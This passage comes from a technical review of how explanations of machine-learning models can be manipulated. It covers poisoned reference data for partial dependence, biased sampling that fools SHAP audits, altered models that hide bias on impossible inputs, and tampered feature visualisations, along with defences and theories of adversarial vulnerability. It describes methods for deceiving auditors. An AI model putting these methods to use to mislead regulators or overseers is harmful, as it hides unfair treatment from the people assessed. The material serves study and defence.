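For any negative x1, the output is 1 when x2 is negative, so the partial dependence is −a/(b − a). (The paper prints this without the minus sign, which would make the probability negative.)

| Range of x2 in the reference data | Partial dependence, x1 negative | Partial dependence, x1 positive |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

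The model is the same in every row, yet x1 seems to make no difference on the first dataset and to decide everything on the last. Each curve is correct for its own population, so the deception is in passing off one population as another. For example, a lender whose real applicants had values of x2 from −1 to 3 could give an auditor data in which x2 ran only from −1 to 1, and the curve for x1 would be flat.

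### How far can the curve move?

Let p and q be the distributions of the other features before and after the change, and let f(v, z) be the output when the feature of interest is v and the others are z. The curve at v changes by

∫ f(v, z)·(p(z) − q(z)) dz.

If the output always lies between −B and B, the size of this change is at most B·∫|p(z) − q(z)| dz. Half of that last integral is the total variation distance:

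d_TV(p, q) = ½·∫|p(z) − q(z)| dz.

The curve therefore moves by at most 2B·d_TV. The total variation distance, d_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to any event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Replacing one of n rows gives a distance of at most 1/n, which again limits the effect of a single altered input to 2B/n.

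In the example, widening the range from [−1, 1] to [−1, 3] lowers the density of x2 from 1/2 to 1/4 on the old range and raises it from 0 to 1/4 on the new part. Each part is 2 units long, so the integral is 1 and the distance is 0.5. With B = 1, the limit is 1, but the curve has to stay between 0 and 1, so it couldn't change by more than that anyway. The actual change is 0.25.

The limit is tighter for a model with outputs between 0 and 1. Subtracting 0.5 from every output lowers B to 0.5 without changing the difference between the two averages, so the curve can move by at most d_TV. The change from [−1, 1] to [0, 1] reaches this limit, because the distance is again 0.5 and the curve at x1 = 1 rises by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1.

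If the model changes from f to f′ but the data stay the same, partial dependence can move by at most the largest difference between f and f′ for any input. For example, if f′ adds 0.1 to every output of f, the whole curve rises by 0.1, however many rows the data have.

Partial dependence overwrites a single feature and keeps the others, so it may evaluate the model on combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old who has held a driving licence for 30 years. Two models can therefore make the same predictions for every real driver and still have very different partial dependence curves.

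Baniecki and colleagues compare partial dependence with two methods that avoid such combinations. Conditional dependence averages only over rows where the feature is close to v. Accumulated local effects take the model's average slope at each value of the feature, using only rows near that value, and add up these slopes from the feature's lowest value, v_min, to v.

| Explanation | Limit when the data change | Limit when the model changes |
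|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 2B × distance between the distributions of the other features | Largest difference in output for any input |
| Conditional dependence | 2B × the same distance, among rows close to v | Largest difference in output for a realistic input |
| Accumulated local effects | 2L × (v − v_min) × the largest such distance at any value | (v − v_min) × largest difference in slope for a realistic input |

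Here L is the steepest slope of the model's output.

### Experiments with changed data

Baniecki and colleagues tested partial and conditional dependence on neural networks for three datasets. These were Pima, with 768 patients who may have diabetes; HELOC, with 9,871 borrowers who may not repay; and 5,000 rows of synthetic data. They explained three features of each model, from the least to the most important, at three values each. They altered only two other important features in the reference data, either by adding random noise or by searching for the change that would move the explanation furthest.

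The search could drastically change the explanation in most cases on Pima, but it was often hard to change it much on the synthetic data. Across all the experiments, partial dependence was on average more robust than conditional dependence, probably partly because conditional dependence averages over fewer rows. The search may have missed the worst changes, so explanations it failed to change may still be vulnerable to manipulation.

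They also added random noise to the weights of networks for six datasets, one layer at a time. Partial and conditional dependence changed considerably, as they should when the model changes. Accumulated local effects often changed much less, even when the noise was strong enough to reduce the model's accuracy, which suggests that the explanation reflects the model poorly.

In an earlier study, *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) aimed for particular false conclusions about a model that predicts heart attacks. By altering the reference data, they could bend the model's partial dependence curve for age so that the predicted outcome appeared either to rise or to fall with age. They changed only resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate, leaving the model and the patients' ages alone. The average Jensen–Shannon distance between the original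 and altered features, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1, was 0.027 for the rising curve and 0.021 for the falling one. An auditor who compared the features one at a time could easily overlook this. Unusual combinations of values might be easier to spot, but this measure doesn't cover them.

More complex models were generally easier to misrepresent. For gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, the mean squared change in the age curve rose from 0.000001 with 10 trees to 0.000321 with 320. The larger figure means the curve typically moved by only about 0.02 in predicted probability, which could reverse a shallow trend but not a steep one. For a linear model, the data can shift the curve up or down but can't change its slope, which is always the feature's weight.

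### Changing the sample behind SHAP values

Data can also mislead an auditor when every row is genuine. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, imagine a company whose model gives one group better results than another, for instance men better results than women. The company says that the difference comes from legitimate features. To check, the auditor compares women with men using Shapley values and averages the results over many pairs. The averages add up to the gap between the groups:

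sum of all features' values = average output for women − average output for men.

A large value for sex in the global explanation would show that the model uses it directly. For privacy reasons, the company sends only a sample of 200 men and 200 women. It chooses the women at random but favours men whose inclusion makes sex look unimportant, while keeping the model's outputs for the sampled men close to those for all men.

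Laberge and colleagues carried out 46 such attacks on four datasets. The attacks reduced the sensitive feature's value by a median of about 90% for data on reoffending and bank marketing, and about 50% for data on incomes and on crime in different communities. The auditor already had the model's outputs for everybody and used two statistical tests to compare them with the outputs for the sample, but the tests consistently failed to detect the fraud.

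The attack relies on interactions between features. All women share one value for sex and all men share another, so in a linear model the contribution of sex is the same whichever men the company picks. The attack also relies on the company choosing the sample, so an auditor could prevent it by drawing the names at random.

### Changing the model

Under guidelines from the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners, insurers that use tree-based models should submit plots relating each feature to the predictions. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, show that an insurer could make partial dependence plots look neutral by altering the model, even if the regulator can examine the data. The altered model makes the same predictions as the original for real customers, but different ones for the unrealistic combinations of feature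 values that partial dependence creates.

Suppose that a model predicts 0.20 claims a year for 20-year-old drivers and 0.10 for the average driver. When the regulator sets everyone's age to 20, suppose that 80% of the resulting drivers are impossible because they have held a licence for too long. If the altered model outputs 0.075 for these, the average is

0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.10,

and 20-year-olds appear to get the same predictions as everyone else. Real 20-year-olds still get 0.20. The trick depends on having enough impossible drivers. If they made up only 20% of the total, even an output of zero for all of them would leave the average at 0.16.

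Xin and colleagues flattened the curves for drivers' age and vehicle value in data on about 100,000 French car insurance policies, and the curves for age and race in the COMPAS data on reoffending in Florida. The attack also worked when features were only weakly correlated. In a simulation with six features and a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, the altered model kept 92.09% of the original predictions on average. The attack largely flattened the curve of a feature that mattered and gave a rising curve to one that had no effect. It also raised the irrelevant feature's permutation importance, although it was not designed to do so.

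The other 8% or so of predictions change, which is a drawback for the attacker. The altered model has to classify inputs as realistic or impossible, and when it misclassifies a real customer as impossible, that customer gets a false prediction. Making the model classify inputs as impossible more readily generally improves the false curve but changes more real predictions.

### Concepts and feature visualisations

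TCAV, which tests how much a concept such as stripes matters to a class such as zebras, depends on a small set of example images. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, changed images of stripes by at most 8/255 per colour value, without changing the network, InceptionV1, or the pictures of zebras. They used a version of the score that averages the size of the concept's effect instead of counting how often the effect is positive. Across four layers, the score for stripes fell from 0.66–0.90 to 0.17–0.44, whereas random noise lowered it only to 0.61–0.67. Other changes made corgis look important for recognising honeycombs.

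These changes also worked on most of the layers tested in two differently designed networks, so the attacker may not need the exact model being examined. An altered set of concept images can affect every later explanation that uses it, whereas an altered photograph affects only its own explanation.

The same perturbations disrupted a form of feature visualisation that steers the picture of a neuron towards a chosen concept. Two runs with ordinary images of stripes were 0.26 apart on a measure of visual difference, while runs with the altered images were 1.34 and 1.39 away from them.

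Changing the network gives an attacker more control over feature visualisations. These generated images never look like photographs, so a network can process the two differently. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added components to InceptionV1 that made its units' visualisations show arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa. When they manipulated every unit in the last layer, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. In a ResNet-50, they gave all 512 units in one layer almost the same visualisation, with no change in accuracy.

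Someone who inspects the network's design could find such additions. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues avoid this in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) by retraining the existing weights. Their training penalises changes in the network's response to ordinary images, so its performance does not drop much. On small networks, the visualisation became a nearly perfect copy of the target image. On a ResNet-50, it reproduced parts of the target, such as a Dalmatian's eyes and fur pattern, but not the overall composition.

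Geirhos and colleagues concede that an attacker may rarely be able to alter a network in this way. They find it more worrying that ordinary networks also process feature visualisations largely along different paths from those they use for photographs. A visualisation may therefore reveal little about how a unit handles real images, even when nobody has tampered with the network.

### Choosing a misleading summary

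A global surrogate can match every decision a model makes while using different features. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone over 65, and in the reference data everyone over 65 receives a pension and nobody else does. The rule "refuse if the applicant receives a pension" agrees with the model on every application in that data but does not use age.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove that an explanation can mislead even when it agrees perfectly with the model's predictions. They argue that this risk arises when a forbidden feature can be reconstructed from other features. In their user study, misleading explanations increased experts' trust in a model they would otherwise have distrusted.

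An auditor could expose the false rule by changing an applicant's age, leaving the pension as it is and running the model again. High fidelity on the reference data can't replace this test, because both rules give the same result for everyone in the data.

Sometimes the developer doesn't need a surrogate to mislead people. In the drug model, the dose helps half the patients and harms the other half, so the partial dependence curve is flat. A developer could publish this accurate curve and leave out the separate curves for each genetic variant.

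### Local methods that use reference data

SHAP values for a single prediction are also vulnerable to changes in the reference data. In the toy loan model, the Shapley value of x1 is the applicant's x1 minus the average x1 in the reference data. For the applicant at (0.5, 0), this value is 0 when x1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the data. If the lender uses only applicants with x1 between 0.6 and 1, the average is 0.8 and the Shapley value becomes −0.3. x1 then appears to count heavily against this applicant, although neither the application nor the model has changed.

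LIME and SHAP are also vulnerable to changes in the model, because they run it on artificial inputs. Baniecki and Biecek describe an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a biased model detects such inputs and gives them harmless outputs, so that race no longer appears to be the most important feature. Xin and colleagues based their attack on Slack's. The plain gradient uses no reference data, so changing the data can't affect it unless someone retrains the model.

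### Defences

Auditors can defend against false reference data most directly by collecting the data or drawing the sample themselves. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek's attack assumes that the auditor has no access to the original data. If privacy prevents full access, an independent party could choose the rows.

Plotting every individual curve that a partial dependence curve averages also helps. In the x1·x2 example, each curve jumps from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so the plot shows that x1 matters even when the average is flat. Xin and colleagues found that the full set of curves revealed anomalies in their altered COMPAS model. Showing only the 10th and 90th percentiles revealed much less, and they warn that an attacker might be able to make the anomalies less visible. They also recommend checking how strongly the features are correlated, and using an interpretable model when a complex one has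 no substantial advantage.

Several defences for SHAP avoid unrealistic inputs. Some fill in missing features with plausible values, while another scores the artificial inputs for abnormality and removes the most abnormal ones. These methods can reveal bias that a model shows on realistic inputs but not on unrealistic ones. They are unlikely to help against a biased sample of real people, because nothing in the sample is abnormal.

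Conditional dependence also uses only realistic inputs, so a model that gives misleading outputs only on impossible inputs can't distort it. But it was less robust to changed data in the experiments, and it combines the effects of correlated features. For example, if driving experience affects the model's predictions but age doesn't, the curve for age will still slope because the two are correlated.

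Bareeva and colleagues report a simple, effective defence for feature visualisation that recovers what a manipulated feature really responds to. Earlier work they cite also manipulated the method of checking which real photographs activate a unit most strongly, so that check is not a complete safeguard. None of the defences that Baniecki and Biecek list clearly deals with altered reference data or attacks on concept-based explanations.

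### What access does each attack need?

| What the attacker changes | Access to data or model | Knowledge of the model | Explanations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input | Ability to alter that input | Usually its weights, sometimes only its outputs | One |
| Reference data | Ability to alter or select the data | Its outputs may be enough | All that use the data |
| Concept images | Ability to alter the images | A similar model may be enough | All that use the concept |
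| The model | Ability to replace the model without anyone inspecting its code | Full | Potentially all |
| The summary | Ability to write or choose the summary | Its outputs may be enough | The summary itself |

Changing one input requires little authority, but it often requires detailed knowledge of the model, which few applicants have. Lenders and insurers usually have every kind of access listed in the table, and they may have a reason to mislead a regulator. Global explanations are therefore fairly hard to manipulate for the people a model is used to assess, but not for the organisation that runs it. The regulator can't solve this by asking for local explanations instead, since the same organisation normally supplies those too.

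## When does adversarial vulnerability call for a global explanation?

Someone who finds an adversarial example can ask why the model misclassified that input, or why so many similar inputs fool the model. Local explanations address the first question, but even many accurate ones may not answer the second.

In the toy loan model, changing x2 alone can reverse the decision for any applicant with x1 between 0.25 and 0.35. An analyst could collect these applicants' gradients and learn that x2 affects each decision, but not how the ripple got into the model. Repayment may rise and fall with x2 in the lender's records, in which case other lenders' models probably have the same weakness. Or the ripple may be an accident of training that a second model, trained on the same records, would not have. The formula is the same in both cases, so the gradients are the same, as is the partial dependence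 curve, which uses only the model's outputs. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst has to compare the model with the records or with other models.

### One perturbation for most images

Some perturbations work on nearly every input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, call a perturbation v universal if it meets two conditions:

- its size, ‖v‖, is no greater than a limit ξ;
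- for an image x drawn at random, the prediction for x + v differs from the prediction for x with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is small.

They computed one such perturbation for each of six ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 training images and letting each colour value change by up to 10 of its 256 levels. They then added each perturbation to 50,000 other photographs. The table shows the share of predictions that changed.

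| Network | With its own perturbation | With the one for VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |

These rates count changed predictions, not errors. All six networks are now old, and none had a defence. Still, a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's predictions on new photographs. Further training on perturbed images helped VGG-F only a little, since a new universal perturbation still changed 76.2% of its predictions.

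Adversarial vulnerability calls for a global explanation when the same perturbation v works on most other photographs too, because this is a fact about the network and a whole population of images, as in G(f, P). A local explanation can describe each altered photograph separately, and the usual argument for local explanations assumes that an adversarial example is a single changed input of this kind. Averaging also offers no protection if the attacker can add v to every row of the reference data.

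Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia (2022), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Susceptible to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for single perturbations that disturb explanations across many images. They measured the change in each heat map relative to the size of the original map, so 0 means no change. These are the averages for a VGG-16 network on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet:

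| Perturbation | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.407 | 0.278 |
| Universal, aimed at predictions | 0.540 | 0.408 |
| Universal, aimed at explanations | 0.598 | 0.531 |
| Computed separately for each image | 0.777 | 0.749 |

Beyond the change caused by random noise, the best universal perturbation caused about half as much change as perturbations tailored to each image. The method doesn't require the predicted class to stay the same, so some of the change may come from altered predictions. An attacker can also combine the two aims. In *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024) changed most of two ImageNet classifiers' predictions with universal perturbations that kept the heat maps fairly similar to the originals.

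*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) proposes that a universal perturbation works on many images because it contains features of its own that the network recognises, while the photograph underneath acts like noise in comparison. A perturbation made for one image acts like noise to the network on its own, and works only in combination with that image.

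### Fragile but predictive features

The best-known explanation for adversarial vulnerability in general also relies on features that people don't notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over the data. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

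Suppose a faint texture measures +0.01 on average in pictures of dogs and −0.01 in pictures of cats, and an attacker can shift it by 8/255, or about 0.03. The attacker can move the average for dogs to about −0.02, so the texture now points to "cat". A feature that measured +0.2 for dogs and −0.2 for cats would still point to the right animal after the same attack. Usefulness and robustness are both defined as averages over a population, so nobody can establish either from one picture.

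To test whether real classifiers use such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed each training image so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, and then labelled it with that class. The resulting training set looked mislabelled to people. The researchers trained new classifiers on it and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
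|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The model in the last row did better than that even though every visible feature in its training set pointed to a wrong class, so the perturbations must have contained something that also helps to classify ordinary images.

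This account also predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between models that learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the data behind the last row, and adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from that data.

### Bugs as well as features

Other adversarial examples don't fit this account. Preetum Nakkiran made some that fool one network but not other networks trained in the same way. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) called such examples adversarial bugs and repeated the relabelling experiment with them. Accuracy on ordinary images was 7.8% to 11.3%, about what guessing would achieve.

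To measure how common bugs are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points. If an attack on the first network hardly changed the copies' outputs, they counted it as a bug. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, 64.3% of successful attacks counted as bugs under the loosest version of this test when the L∞ limit was 1/255, compared with 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs therefore seem to matter mostly for very small perturbations.

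The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours models whose error stays low when their weights change slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not make the features harder to manipulate. Manipulating them took an average L∞ change of 0.013 with or without the method, and 0.051 after adversarial training.

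*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether non-robust features are as useful as Ilyas and colleagues suggest. It argues that if these features were as useful as natural ones, models should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

Another difficulty is that removing non-robust features from the data doesn't produce a very robust model. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set restricted to the features that an adversarially trained model uses, and ordinary training on it gave some robustness. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, however, robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks were not bugs; the new model had apparently built fragile features out of images that were supposed to contain only robust ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests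 that this could happen because a non-robust feature may respond to a small part of a robust one, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Fragility would then depend on how a model processes the data as well as on the data.

### Features that share neurons

A more recent account attributes adversarial vulnerability to superposition inside the network. The network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts share neurons and interfere with each other.

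Suppose a network must identify which of four classes has the most evidence, but can store only two numbers. It can store the evidence for class 1 minus that for class 3, and the evidence for class 2 minus that for class 4. If the evidence is (0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1), the stored numbers are 0.5 and 0.4, and the network correctly predicts class 1. If each value then changes by 0.03, to (0.57, 0.53, 0.13, 0.07), class 1 still has the most evidence, but the stored numbers become 0.44 and 0.46, so the network predicts class 2. Half of the change in the difference between the stored numbers comes from classes 3 and 4, which are irrelevant to the choice between 1 and 2. A network that stored all four values separately would still predict class 1.

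Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks on tasks like this. When a network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and they closely followed the direction that the theory predicts:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_new − w_old),

where W converts the input into the stored numbers, and w_new and w_old are the directions that represent the new and old classes. For the four-class example, this gives (−1, 1, 1, −1), the pattern of changes above. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.92 to 0.97.

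The theory also explains when attacks transfer from one network to another. If nothing in the data determines which concepts share neurons, two networks will probably arrange them differently. Only 5% of attacks transferred between such networks. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers that they forced to represent classes in few dimensions. They used only the weights of the last layer to calculate how an attack from one class to another should affect the scores of all the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation with real attacks was 0.89 when the network had two dimensions for its ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. A global property of the network could therefore predict the form of attacks on individual images, but only when the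 network had few dimensions for its classes. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In their toy models, more superposition made networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, they could only measure superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The approximation was more accurate for more robust networks, which suggests less superposition. Attacked images also activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary ones in the network's last stage. But nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in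 a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could not test whether reducing it would make the network more robust.

### Class regions that fill the input space

Universal perturbations push most images towards a few dominant labels, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how large such regions are. For each class, they considered every possible input to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9, including inputs that look like random noise. They sampled this region by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident. One of their measures of the region's dimension is the participation ratio:

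(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one direction. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3.

Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class had a ratio of about 10, while an undefended network's region for a class had a ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image, so a small step is enough to enter it. This predicts that more robust networks will have regions that are lower in dimension and further from a random input. Both predictions held across 18 networks, but even the most robust ones had ratios of about 250, far above that of real photographs.

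The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two measurements are connected. If a region is close to the starting noise, the samples barely move before the search stops, so they still vary in nearly every direction, as the noise did. The results are also correlations. Adversarial training could reduce the dimension and increase robustness separately, and nobody had trained these networks specifically to have low-dimensional regions.

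### Where the accounts conflict

The geometric and superposition accounts of adversarial vulnerability are compatible, even though the first attributes it to too many dimensions and the second to too few. Salvatore and colleagues measure a region of possible images, while Stevinson and colleagues count the dimensions a network uses internally. A network can compress an image into a few numbers and still assign an enormous variety of images to each class.

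A more serious disagreement is over what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it depends on the data and the permitted perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its neurons. If Stevinson and colleagues are right, giving a network more neurons should make it more robust even when the data stay the same. This happened in the toy task, but the label there depends directly on the evidence, so there may be few misleading patterns to learn. Networks trained on photographs could easily have both kinds of weakness.

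The relabelling experiment doesn't settle the matter, because Gorton and Lewis can explain it too, by supposing that perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn. Crawford and colleagues' results suggest a single cause is unlikely, since the mix of bugs and features changes with the size of the perturbation.

### Robust training and readable gradients

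The gradient of an ordinary image classifier usually looks like noise. In 2019, Tsipras et al. and Etmann et al. reported that robust classifiers have gradients that make more sense to people. If one repeatedly changes an image in the direction that raises the score for some class, an ordinary network produces a grainy version of the original picture, while an adversarially trained one produces a picture that starts to look like the chosen class.

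Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple problem with two normally distributed classes. Suppose the class averages differ by 2 in the first feature and by 0.2 in the second, and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The best ordinary classifier weights the features in the ratio 1 to 10, so it relies mostly on the second, which varies little within each class but is easy for an attacker to shift. Robust training acts as if both variances were larger. For one strength of training (λ = 1 in their formula), the weights become about 0.38 and 0.09, so the first feature counts about four times as much as the second. The gradient then points much closer to the direction a person would expect, from one class average to the other.

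Later work found such gradients without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, observed them with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its predictions for many noisy copies of an input. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports them even in networks that are not very robust. These networks were adversarially trained with a low limit on the perturbation and are about as accurate as ordinary ones.

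However, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that gradients are most meaningful at intermediate levels of robustness. They are less meaningful in weakly robust models, which seems to conflict with the 2020 result, although "weak" may mean different things in the two papers. Gradients are also less meaningful in excessively robust models, which are less accurate too.

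A gradient that looks better is not necessarily more faithful. If an ordinary network relies on patterns that people can't see, a noisy heat map may be accurate, and a tidier one would hide some of them. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such a network can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. To get both, developers have to change how they train the model.

The improvement can also differ between classes. In one of the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied, with a robust accuracy of about 71%, adjusting noise until the network classified it as a deer, a dog or a horse produced recognisable animals. These were the classes with the lowest-dimensional regions. For most other classes, the adjusted image still looked like noise.
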